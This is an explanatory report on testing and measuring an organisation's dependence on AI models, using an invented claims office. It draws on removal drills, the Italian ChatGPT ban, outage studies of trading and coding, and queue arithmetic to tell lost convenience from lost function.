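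The same goes for anything else that people share, such as old software with a licence for five users. Google runs company-wide drills in which it breaks its own systems, and *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how often problems arose because everyone needed the same thing at once. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. When a drill simulated an earthquake near headquarters, an approvals system kept working, but every important approver was in the disaster area, and so were the people who could have appointed replacements.

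A rotation also spares people most of the strain of a real outage. Two handlers who have a slow day know that their colleagues will keep the queue down and that the model will be back tomorrow. In an outage, they would watch 240 claims a day pile up without knowing when the model would return.

Having some people on each system can cause trouble. AMC PSO warns hospitals about this risk when some staff are still logged in while others have moved to paper. If an unaided handler keeps notes in a spreadsheet, a colleague who answers the customer's call won't see them.

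### Switching it off for everyone

Switching the model off for the whole team for one day gives the insurer 360 unaided decisions and reduces capacity by 280 claims, the same as ten days of rotation. The rotation fits within the team's spare capacity, while the switch-off leaves 240 customers waiting. The insurer could start with a one-hour switch-off, during which 75 claims would arrive and the team would close 45. The team would clear the remaining 30 within a day.

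Google's drills also started small, and grew as teams fixed the problems that earlier drills had exposed. Each test needs a plan for reversing it, and a central team of experts watches every test and steps in when something goes wrong. If a team already knows that its service would fail, the service can "prefail", which means that Google records the failure without causing a pointless outage. If the insurer knows that its payment system can't release money without the model, it should fix that before switching anything off. Google also keeps some of its key experts out of the drill. A claims office might do the same by running its test in a week when the one handler who remembers the old software is on holiday.

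*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found that several authors don't consider live tests essential, but it concludes that they are generally preferable if the engineers can control the fault. The objection to testing on a copy is that it may be set up differently from the live system.

A switch-off can also be so safe that it tests very little. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that turned off its information system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning, after user guides, training sessions and mock drills. Staff wrote 22 prescriptions in that time. This was sensible for patient safety, but it shows little about how the hospital would cope on a Monday morning. AMC PSO recommends holding drills on different shifts, on workdays and at weekends.

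The insurer could run the test when its vendor takes the model down for a planned upgrade, instead of arranging a switch-off itself, as long as it has the graders ready. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* similarly reports measurements from three Swedish emergency departments during a major planned update of their records system.

Google has used outages to prevent dependence as well as to measure it. One of its internal services, Chubby, was so reliable that other teams began to assume it would never fail. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that, in response, engineers cause a controlled outage in any quarter when nothing has gone wrong. Teams that have come to depend on Chubby unreasonably soon find out. A claims office that worked without the model for one morning each quarter would probably notice a lapsed licence within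 three months.

Drills on live work find many problems. Bentley and colleagues ran 74 simulations and found 106 different safety threats, of which 41 concerned resources or the system, 36 skills, 21 equipment and 8 medication. Four needed fixing immediately. Stærk and colleagues found 30 system errors in 36 simulations. Both sets of simulations rehearsed cardiac arrests, though, and the totals partly reflect how hard people looked. The problems found aren't always fixed, and *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* notes that some programmes resolve most of the threats they find while others resolve few.

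### How much notice to give

If handlers had a week's notice that the model would be switched off, they would find the manual and deal with their difficult claims beforehand. That would make the test safer but less informative about an outage, which comes without warning.

Losing the model unexpectedly may itself do some harm. In a 2026 experiment, 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest did timed verbal, mathematical and writing tasks. Some had ChatGPT throughout and some never expected it. The rest had been promised it, but a staged IT fault took it away. These students wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected any help. Everyone could then try to improve their answers with an "advanced AI model" that, unknown to them, gave wrong ones. The students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the second model's wrong ones.

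These are preliminary results from about 24 students per group. Nobody warned the students that ChatGPT would be removed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have helped. The readiness to accept wrong answers also has an innocent explanation, since people who know they have done badly have more reason to want help.

If the result holds for claims handlers, the risk continues after the model comes back. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues seems to conflict with this, because programmers caught more hidden defects straight after a visible failure. But those programmers had seen the AI make a mistake, which is a reason to doubt it, whereas the students had only missed having it. The insurer can't know how its handlers will react, so it should check a larger sample of claims for a day or two after a switch-off.

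A reasonable compromise is to announce the test but not the date. Bentley and colleagues sent monthly emails saying there would be unannounced simulations. Children's Hospital Los Angeles gave no notice of its drills in one ward and two clinics, and the staff asked for more of them. The insurer could announce the date of its first switch-off and make the second a surprise. People might do better the second time because they have practised, so comparing the two would tend to understate how much surprise hurts performance.

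### Four days without a chatbot

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one and gave an interview afterwards. The researchers recruited 11 people and excluded one for not following the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others included a DJ and a private English teacher.

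Some participants gave up on tasks or put them off until the study was over. Some lowered their standards, like the graduate student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Participants often underestimated how long work would take, and the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime to make up for it. Many were reluctant to bother people with questions, although some who asked found people more helpful than a model. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

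The diaries are useful as a list of things to watch for. Postponed tasks, lower standards and overtime could each make a team's output look normal when it isn't. But the study can't show how common these reactions are or how much the work suffered, because nobody measured the work. The participants were heavy users who had agreed to abstain and knew when the abstention would end. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. The number of diary entries isn't very informative either, because the total of 200 is exactly the minimum the researchers required.

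Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption as a sign that people had rearranged their work around the models, and argue against treating it as a loss of skill. The diaries aren't enough to tell whether they are right, and all ten participants said using the models had hindered their learning.

### Signs of an invalid test

A removal test is invalid if people didn't really work without the model, or if the insurer changed something else at the same time.

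| Sign | How it misleads | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret use of AI | Unaided work looks faster or more accurate | Someone closes 30 claims "by hand", or admits it in an anonymous survey |
| Postponed claims | The hardest claims drop out | Assigned claims are still open, or totals jump the next day |
| Extra staff or overtime | The loss of speed disappears | The hours worked are higher than usual, including those of managers who helped |
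| A quiet day | No queue forms | Fewer than 600 claims arrived |

Overtime is easy to miss if the insurer counts only claims. A handler who closes 18 claims in eight hours would close about 22 in ten, the same daily total as before adoption, so the slowdown would not show up in the test.

According to *Uncovering success stories*, most of the Canadian emergency departments in the study brought in extra staff for their simulations, and teams picked times when the department was usually less busy. Both choices protect patients and suit a training programme, but an insurer that wants to know whether 20 handlers can cope has to run the test with only those 20.

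Secret use is the hardest to prevent, as Shen and Tamkin found with their programmers. The insurer will get more honest answers about secret use if it promises not to punish anyone. Those answers matter because handlers who turn to a chatbot on their phones during a test will probably do so in an outage too, and may paste customers' medical details into it.

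## What outages and bans have shown

An organisation can also lose its model outside a planned test, when a vendor's servers fail or a regulator blocks a service. Researchers have used several such events to measure how much people relied on ChatGPT, and an insurer could learn from its own outages in the same way.

### How an accident can serve as a test

The main advantage of studying outages is that nobody in the office chooses when they happen. Participants in the four-day withdrawal study by Oh and colleagues knew when it would begin and end, and METR's developers could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A claims handler who loses the model in an outage can't prepare for it or decline to take part.

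An outage is close to random if its cause is unrelated to the work, such as a server fault in another country. But overloaded services tend to fail at busy times, and a ban begins on a particular date, which may be just before a holiday. Researchers therefore need something to compare the outage or ban with.

Researchers can subtract the change among people who kept their access from the change among those who lost it over the same days, as in the branch-office example. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the weeks before. They can also compare people with themselves, for example by comparing ten to twelve on Tuesday with the same two hours on the previous five working days. This rules out differences between people, but it doesn't account for other events on the Tuesday, such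 as a storm.

Neither comparison helps if something else failed at the same time. In *Market Efficiency When Machines Access Information*, Barbopoulos, Dai and colleagues (2026) used cloud outages to study how automated reading of company filings affects share prices. They warn that such outages are best interpreted as "bundled disruptions". If the claims office loses the model and its email on the same morning, the slowdown reflects the loss of both.

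Workarounds make the effect look smaller. If some people find another way in that is just as good,

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of people with a workaround).

In the invented claims team, each handler gets through 14 fewer claims a day without the model. If five of the 20 handlers keep up their usual pace with a chatbot on their phones, the team's average falls by only 10.5, from 32 to 21.5, instead of by 14. In practice, workarounds are rarely this good or this quick. People also lose time looking for them, so the first hours of an outage may look worse than a long spell without the model would.

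### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and people in Italy lost access until 28 April. Software developers are convenient to study because many work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) appeared while the ban was still in force. It compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional developers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

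The estimate that output fell by half after Italy banned ChatGPT is out of date. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper it came from with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which analyzes more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, and recorded whether each user produced anything each day. On an average day, 23% did. The ban changed that share by an estimated +0.6 percentage points (95% interval roughly −0.9 to +2.1), which rules out a fall of half on this measure.

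It isn't obvious why the result changed so much. Kreitmeir and Raschky found similar patterns when they measured how much developers wrote, not just whether they wrote, so the yes-or-no measure probably isn't the reason. Their day-by-day estimates also show no collapse in the first two days that a four-day average could have hidden. The sample is a more likely explanation, since it more than quadrupled and no longer consisted only of professionals. The handling of the season may also have mattered, because Good Friday fell a week after the ban began.

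In the later version, the effects differed by experience. Users whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, whom it calls less experienced, became slightly more likely to produce something, and other developers accepted more of their proposed changes. Only the increase in accepted changes clearly survives a correction for testing many outcomes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving newcomers faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty, or had distracted them. Longer-standing users showed no clear change in overall output, though they seemed to resolve fewer reported problems. When the researchers compared people working on the same project, the longer-standing Italian users were about a fifth less likely to produce something on a given day.

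Many Italians also got round the ban. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, the share of Italian Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale, and it averaged about 21 points above normal over the week. Use of the harder-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on office machines. Still, the ban only made ChatGPT harder to reach, so Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower bound.

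Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a third answer in *Beyond Code*. They followed developers from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Eight working days | 16 weeks |
| Output overall | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
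| Output of newer users | Slightly up | Down 15.2% |
| Output of longer-standing users | No clear change | No significant change |

The length of the study periods can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture how developers work, because developers design, write, test and revise in cycles. But they already found a drop of about 8% in the first week of the ban, which covers nearly the same days as the other study. The two papers also define newer users differently, as roughly the newest half of accounts in one and the newest quarter in the other. Neither definition measures skill well, since an experienced programmer may have a new account.

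Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard, while Bonabi and colleagues say neither had yet launched in Europe. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues therefore compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not fully support. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They consider these results similar, and the difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect a smaller drop in the first group if some people had switched to Copilot.

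Their check for VPNs is weaker. They looked at only the first week, assuming few people would have set up a VPN by then, and found much the same effects. But according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day.

Together, the later studies suggest that the ban did little or moderate harm to developers' output, but they do not settle whether newcomers gained or lost. The ban provides even less evidence about deskilling, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and hardly anyone could have lost a skill through disuse in that time.

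### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages are shorter than the Italian ban, but there are more of them, and stock exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that people traded fewer American shares while ChatGPT was down. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, the study used eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level.

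Trading dropped about half an hour after a ChatGPT outage began. The delay fits investors using ChatGPT to read and think before they trade. If they had been using it to place orders, trading should have dropped immediately. The drop was also larger for companies that had published news that day, which is when there is most to read.

That study covers a huge number of trades but only eight outages. All the trades in one outage share the same market conditions, so a few unusual afternoons could shift the result. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) used 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 and looked only at retail investors, meaning individuals trading for themselves. It compared trading in each share during each five-minute interval with the same minutes on the previous five trading days. During outages, retail volume was 5.6% lower and the number of retail trades was 6.3% lower.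 A placebo test found no significant effect.

The researchers disagree about whether the missing trades were a loss. In Xiaoxue He's data, the market worked better in some ways without ChatGPT. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 2.5%, and prices swung about 9% less. Xiaoxue He argues that ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas at the same time, so they overreact together. Cheng and colleagues also found smaller price swings during outages, but interpret them as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. They conclude that ChatGPT makes share prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* similarly finds that prices took longer to absorb news during outages.

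None of these outage studies has data on who was using ChatGPT, what they asked, or whether they switched to a competitor when it failed. A 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic, *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?*, addresses the question of switching. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, the paper covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025, and treats a severe failure of one provider separately from a failure of several. If share prices barely react when one provider fails but react strongly when several do, investors were probably switching, and the studies of ChatGPT alone have underestimated how much investors rely on AI.

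### What a fall in activity proves

If trading falls every time ChatGPT fails, and not at the same hour on other days, some investors must have been using it in a way that affected their trading. Acceptance rates and surveys are much weaker evidence of this. But a fall in activity doesn't show that anyone had lost the ability to trade without ChatGPT, because an investor who expects it back within two hours may prefer to wait.

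Suppose the invented claims office loses its model for two hours. About 150 claims arrive, and the team could close 90 by hand, but it closes only 40 because half the handlers answer emails while they wait for the model to return. A manager who took 40 as the number of claims the team can close by hand would underestimate it by more than half.

A longer outage would help to distinguish handlers who are waiting for the model from those who can't work without it. If handlers close very little in the first half hour but reach their usual unaided pace by the third, they were waiting. If they are still stuck in the third hour, they probably can't do the work or no longer have the tools for it. A surge in closed claims once the model returns also suggests that handlers had postponed them.

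An office that seems to lose nothing in an outage is just as easy to misread, because workarounds or extra mistakes can hide the loss. The trading studies show why counting activity isn't enough. Researchers agree that people traded less but disagree about whether that made the market better or worse.

As with a planned test, even a well-measured drop in quality wouldn't prove deskilling.

### When an older model remains

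In June 2026, users lost access to Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, three days after its release. Older models stayed available, so people who had built their work around one of those could go back to it. The suspension therefore tested how people switch models more than how they work without one. Three days was also too short for people to forget skills such as valuing a roof, or for offices to cancel their old software licences.

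For an insurer, a similar event would show how much the newest version adds and whether the instructions written for the older one still work, but not how the handlers manage by hand. The same suspension a year later could be much more disruptive, because by then the office might have rewritten its procedures for the new model and the vendor might have retired the old one.

### 3 September 2026

Many organisations plan to switch to a second supplier if the first fails. On the morning of 3 September 2026, several suppliers failed at about the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations for those three services, and Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise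 Resilience Gap*, adds a fourth.

| Service | Explanation | Duration (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | A routing error | About 7:43 to 8:17, with more errors later |
| Claude | An infrastructure problem | Over by 9:16 |
| Grok | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis | About three and a half hours for some services |
| Gemini, for software that connects to it | None, as Google posted no incident | A shorter period, according to outside monitors |

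Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that no vendor has linked the incidents. The most suggestive detail is that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and runs the Memphis centre, also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", though Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* notes that the company didn't name them. The overlap may have been partly or entirely a coincidence.

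Still, the apology shows that AI companies can share infrastructure that their customers never see. An insurer could sign contracts with two competing suppliers and find that both depend on the same building. Customers can also spread an outage from one supplier to another. If thousands of offices switch to the same second supplier within ten minutes, the extra traffic may overload it. Testing the second supplier on a quiet day would not reveal either problem.

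Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable for 1% of the insurer's 2,000 working hours a year, or 20 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 0.2 hours,

or 12 minutes a year. But if the second supplier is also down for a tenth of the time that the first one is, the insurer will have neither for two hours a year, which is ten times as long. A second contract still removes most of the lost time in this example. What it can't do is replace people who can work without any model, because they are all the office has left during those two hours. How to design a fallback for them is a separate matter.

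### How often outages happen

Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting website Downdetector, has counted disruptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026), the four services had six high-disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counts if American users report more than ten times as many problems with a service as on its median day.

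These figures don't mean that AI services became more than eight times less reliable. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* lists 39 of the 51 days for Claude, seven for Gemini, three for Copilot and two for ChatGPT. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, before its use grew. More users send more reports even if the service fails no more often, and a low median makes the threshold easier to pass. A service with a median of five reports a day needs only 51, while one with a median of 2,000 needs more than 20,000. Claude passed its threshold on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, which suggests that the median no longer described a normal day. Without Claude, the count for early 2026 is 12 days, compared with at most six a year before.

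Conversely, the method is more likely to miss bad days at a service that fails often and steadily, because users report many problems even on an ordinary day, which raises the median. Reports also don't show how long an outage lasted or what share of requests failed, so a ten-minute outage and one that lasts all morning could each count as one bad day.

An insurer therefore can't use Ookla's counts to work out how many hours it will lose next year. The counts are a good reason to expect interruptions, but the insurer's own records will be far more useful for planning.

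### What to log in the next outage

Before an outage begins, the office has to decide what to record during it, because nobody will have time to design a form with 20 handlers asking when the model will be back. Much of the information is already in the claims system, and each handler should be able to record the rest in a minute or two.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| When each tool failed and recovered in this office | The vendor may report different times, or nothing at all |
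| What failed, such as no proposals, slow answers or blocked payments | Several things may have failed at once |
| Who lost access and who kept it | Those who kept it can serve as a comparison |
| What each handler used instead, including personal chatbots | Workarounds hide the loss |
| Claims each handler closed in every half hour | The effect may start late or fade |
| Claims that handlers set aside, and when someone finished them | Postponed work can look like lost ability |
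| Hours worked that day and the next | Overtime can hide the slowdown |
| Whether each decision was right | A normal pace can hide more mistakes |

The claims system should keep the same half-hourly figures on ordinary days, so that someone can compare the outage with the same hours on the previous five working days. The figures for the first half hour need care because handlers may still have proposals on screen that arrived before the failure, and claims they finish using those proposals aren't unaided work.

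Handlers should be able to report using a personal chatbot without fear of punishment, for the same reason as in a planned test. Asking each handler whether they were working by hand, waiting, or doing something else would also help. This information was unavailable in the studies of Italian developers and share traders, and it would have resolved much of the uncertainty about what their results mean.

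Grading the decisions takes the most work, and one outage won't produce enough of them. Without the model, the invented insurer would make at most 90 decisions in a two-hour outage, of which four or five would be wrong at a 5% error rate. It needs about 585 decisions to show that the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, so it would have to combine the records of seven such outages. It should therefore use the same form and grading rules every time, and record which version of the model was in use just before each outage.

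## Telling lost function from lost speed

After a test or an outage, the insurer knows how many claims its handlers closed without the model and how many they got wrong. It still has to decide whether the team had only slowed down or had lost the function. A team may work at 60% of its usual pace and still answer every customer in time, or it may have no queue but give too many customers the wrong answer. The decision depends on the limits that apply and, where the limit is a waiting time, on how long the model is unavailable.

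### How long the queue can grow

In the invented claims office, 600 claims arrive each day and the team closes 360 without the model, so the backlog grows by 240 a day. After *t* days, 240*t* claims are waiting. If the handlers always take the oldest claim first, a claim that arrives at that point waits

240*t* ÷ 360 days.

A claim that arrives after three days waits two days. One that arrives after 15 days waits ten, which is the insurer's limit.

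That customer's ten days run out on day 25. If the model returns before then, the team speeds up and the customer gets an answer in time. Otherwise, the insurer breaks its limit on day 25, but from day 15 it is already accepting claims that it can decide in time only if something changes. A manager who looks for help only after the first late claim has wasted two weeks.

On day 15 the queue doesn't look alarming, because the oldest claim is only six days old. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, an engineer's account of how the company runs its own software queues, recommends watching the age of waiting items as an early warning. This is useful, but in a growing queue the age of the oldest item understates how long a new one will wait. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs*, an article for software engineers, estimates a new item's wait by dividing the length of the queue by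 the rate at which work arrives. On day 15 that gives 3,600 ÷ 600 = 6 days, which is how long the oldest claim has already waited. During an outage the insurer should instead divide by the number of claims it closes each day, which gives a wait of 3,600 ÷ 360 = 10 days for a new claim. The two methods agree only when work leaves as fast as it arrives.

### Why recovery takes longer than the outage

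Suppose the model is away for five working days. The backlog reaches 1,200 claims, but nobody waits more than two days, so judged on time alone the function is safe. Then the model comes back. The team can close 640 claims a day, 600 new ones still arrive, and only the difference reduces the backlog:

1,200 ÷ (640 − 600) = 30 working days.

The backlog from each day of outage takes six days to clear. A second outage within those six weeks would start with claims already waiting. If the model were unavailable for more than one working day in seven, the team would never catch up.

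A team with no spare capacity never clears the backlog left by an outage. InfoQ gives the example of 25 programs that could just keep up with incoming messages. After a ten-minute failure, 3.6 million messages were waiting, and the backlog would have stayed that size indefinitely even with every program working perfectly. Thirty programs would have cleared it in half an hour.

The claims team has a little spare capacity, but it is easy to use up:

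- If one handler is off sick, the spare capacity drops from 40 claims a day to 8, and clearing 1,200 claims would take 150 working days.
- If a tenth of the 1,200 waiting customers ring each day to ask what is happening, and each call takes five minutes, the calls use up all ten of the team's spare hours. The backlog stops shrinking.
- If each claim takes 5% longer because the customer has sent more documents in the meantime, the team can close only about 610 a day, and recovery takes about 25 weeks.

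Software failures can create extra work much as those phone calls do. In a case InfoQ describes, a payment service failed for about eight minutes, and the programs that depended on it kept repeating their requests. Incoming work rose to two and a half times its normal rate, so the queue kept growing for another 40 minutes after the service had recovered. InfoQ also multiplies spare capacity by a measured factor, such as 0.7, because older items can take longer. That would turn the insurer's 30 days into 43, which is too optimistic for a team with so little spare capacity, because extra minutes slow down all 640 claims, not just the last 40.

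The order of work can also change the verdict. Amazon reports that customers of real-time systems prefer to see fresh data first after an outage, and some of its services move old items into a separate queue. This would be a serious mistake for a claims office with a ten-day limit. If the handlers dealt with each day's new claims first, during the five-day outage and after it, they would work through the 1,200 delayed claims at only 40 a day. About 960 of those customers would wait more than ten working days. With the same outage and staff, the insurer could have kept everyone's wait to two days.

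The insurer may also want to limit how long recovery takes. If it wants to clear any backlog within ten working days, an outage can last at most 10 × 40 ÷ 240, or about 1.7 days.

### Too many wrong decisions on the first day

The team can exceed the limit on wrong decisions without any such delay. If handlers get 5% of claims wrong without the model, and a large enough sample has confirmed that rate, the team exceeds the 4% limit on the first day of any outage, however short the queue is. It closes 360 claims that day and gets about 18 wrong, when the limit allows 14. One day's count is too small to prove that the error rate is above 4%, so the evidence has to come from earlier tests.

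Adding staff of the same standard would shorten the queue but not lower the error rate. A team big enough to decide all 600 claims a day by hand would get 30 of them wrong.

The handlers could work more slowly instead. Suppose wrong decisions would fall to 3.5% if each handler closed 15 claims a day rather than 18. The team would then close 300 claims a day and leave 300 open, and waits would first reach ten days on day 20. The function would last four weeks instead of failing immediately. In the extreme case, the insurer could stay within both limits for up to ten days by deciding no claims at all, but each day of stoppage would then take 15 days to clear. The 3.5% is only a guess, so the insurer would have to test whether extra time makes the handlers more accurate.

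Pressure from a queue usually pushes people the other way, toward shortcuts. *Cutting corners and working overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) fitted a mathematical model of service work to a lending centre at a large British bank, and found that temporary shortages of capacity led to a permanent fall in service standards and a loss of revenue. The result comes from one bank, long before chatbots, but it suggests that handlers may learn to take shortcuts during an outage that seems to have only slowed the work. That is a good reason to keep grading decisions during the recovery and for some weeks after the queue has gone.

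### Slower handlers or fewer handlers

The team falls short by 240 claims a day. If the 20 handlers got back their old speed, they would recover

20 × (22 − 18) = 80 claims,

and the shortfall would still be

600 − (20 × 22) = 160 claims.

The ten handlers who left used to close 220 claims a day together. The old team had spare capacity of 60 claims a day, so losing the ten handlers accounts for 160 of the present daily shortfall.

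These shares of the shortfall depend on which change comes first. If the insurer first brought back ten handlers who worked at today's pace, they would close 180 claims and leave a shortfall of 60. Staffing looks more important when it comes first, because each handler's speed matters more in a larger team. The 80 and the 160 show how much the present team could achieve without new staff.

If 600 claims arrive each day and the limit is ten days, the first customer will have waited too long on day 6,000 ÷ *s*, where *s* is the daily shortfall in claims processed.

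| Invented team, without the model | Claims closed per day | Daily shortfall | Day on which it reaches the ten-day limit | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 360 | 240 | 25 | 5% |
| Old speed and accuracy restored | 440 | 160 | 38 | 3% |
| Ten more handlers at today's standard | 540 | 60 | 100 | 5% |
| Both | 660 | None | Never | 3% |

Restoring the old skills would fix the quality failure but only delay the time failure. Ten extra handlers would prevent the time failure for 20 weeks but wouldn't improve quality. A manager who knew only that the team was "40% slower" couldn't have told which remedy the office needed.

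### Counting finished work

The calculations so far have covered decisions, but the customer is waiting for money. The invented office's payment system needs a fraud clearance from the model before it can pay a claim. On a day without the model, the handlers would decide 360 claims, 40% fewer than usual, but could pay none of them.

The best evidence that a change in one task is a poor guide to the finished result comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool, including autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents, which write and edit whole files while the developer watches. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same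 year might have been using it privately.

| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% |

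Developers with an agent changed more than eight times as much code but published only a fifth more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review, and neither can easily replace the other. When they fitted the model to the autocomplete results, it implied that if the amount of code grows by a factor of *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

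(0.75 ÷ *A*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

For autocomplete, *A* is 3.28 and the formula gives 1.54, close to the measured 1.51 for files. The result never exceeds 1.59, however large *A* becomes, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, because people still have to read the code and put it together.

The formula fits partly because the researchers chose its two constants to match these results, and they call the model highly stylised. Developers may also adopt a tool just when they are getting busier, which would exaggerate its effect. Adopters of Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23% more commits. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the figure in the first row, but autocomplete shows much the same decline, and there the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The figure for releases is the least certain because it covers only developers who had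 already published a release in the weeks before adoption, and for two of the three agents with separate results the increase was close to zero.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised the quarterly output of code by 3.6%. Here too, the share of a task that AI performs is a poor guide to how much output would be lost without it.

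Both studies measured the effects of adopting AI, not of losing it. If removing an interactive agent reversed the changes in the table, a developer would write 88% less code but publish only 17% fewer releases. Nobody has shown that removal would reverse them. Releases could fall much further at a company that had let its reviewers go or whose developers had forgotten how to work alone, and the company would have to count its releases to find out.

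For the claims team, a claim is finished when the customer has received the right decision and any money due. The insurer should also count the claims waiting at each step. InfoQ describes a team that tripled the capacity of its own service because its queue was growing, then realised hours later that the delay was in a service further along. Similarly, ten more handlers would not help an insurer whose payments were stuck.

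### From lost convenience to lost function

An insurer should judge each function separately, because the team might still send good refusal letters on a day when it can't pay anyone.

| Verdict | What happens without the model | Evidence the verdict needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost convenience | The same work goes out on the same day, but takes more effort | Normal output, accuracy and working hours, and complete files |
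| Lost speed | Customers wait longer, but within the limit | Arrivals, finished claims and order of work, with a forecast for the longest outage the insurer plans for |
| Lost quality | More decisions are wrong, but within the limit | A graded sample that puts the error rate clearly below the limit |
| Function lost later | The wait is acceptable today but will exceed the limit if the outage continues | The date when the forecast passes the limit |
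| Function lost at once | Too many decisions are wrong, or nobody can complete a necessary step | A graded sample clearly above the limit, or a failed attempt to finish the work |
| No verdict yet | The result could fall on either side of the limit | More cases |

If more than one row applies, the worst one counts. On time alone, the claims team belongs in the fourth row, with day 25 as its date. If the sample confirms the 5% error rate, the function "customers get a correct decision" moves to the fifth row. The function "customers with valid claims get their money" also moves there, and the insurer could check this without a sample by spending an afternoon trying to release a test payment by hand.

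If nobody graded the decisions, a report that the team "coped" for three days shows only that the queue stayed manageable. Missing grades don't count as a pass on decision quality.

### Rare emergencies

A family whose house has burned down needs a hotel that night, so the ten-day limit is too long for them. Without the model to sort the queue, the handlers take claims in order of arrival. If urgent claims have a one-day limit, a family that claims a day and a half into the outage already faces a one-day wait. The office would fail these customers more than three weeks before it broke the ten-day limit.

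A test could easily miss this, because it may include no urgent claims. Even if staff handled six urgent claims perfectly, the true failure rate could still be nearly 40%. The insurer can add urgent claims from old files, including some from the week after a storm, to a replay and see whether anyone picks them out. Until then, the insurer has no verdict on urgent claims, however well the rest of the test went.

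### Tasks that people silently drop

A model may do useful things that nobody listed as part of the job. Suppose it checks every claim for signs that another insurer should share the cost. Without the model, each handler closes 18 claims a day and pays the right amounts, so neither the speed nor the error rate shows that anything is missing. The insurer finds out months later, when it has recovered less money than usual.

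To notice this sooner, someone can compare finished files from an ordinary day with those from a day without the model, checking everything in them, including letters, referrals and requests to other insurers. If a whole type of document is missing from the files for the day without the model, the handlers skipped part of the work, and their 18 claims a day is too high a figure for the full job.

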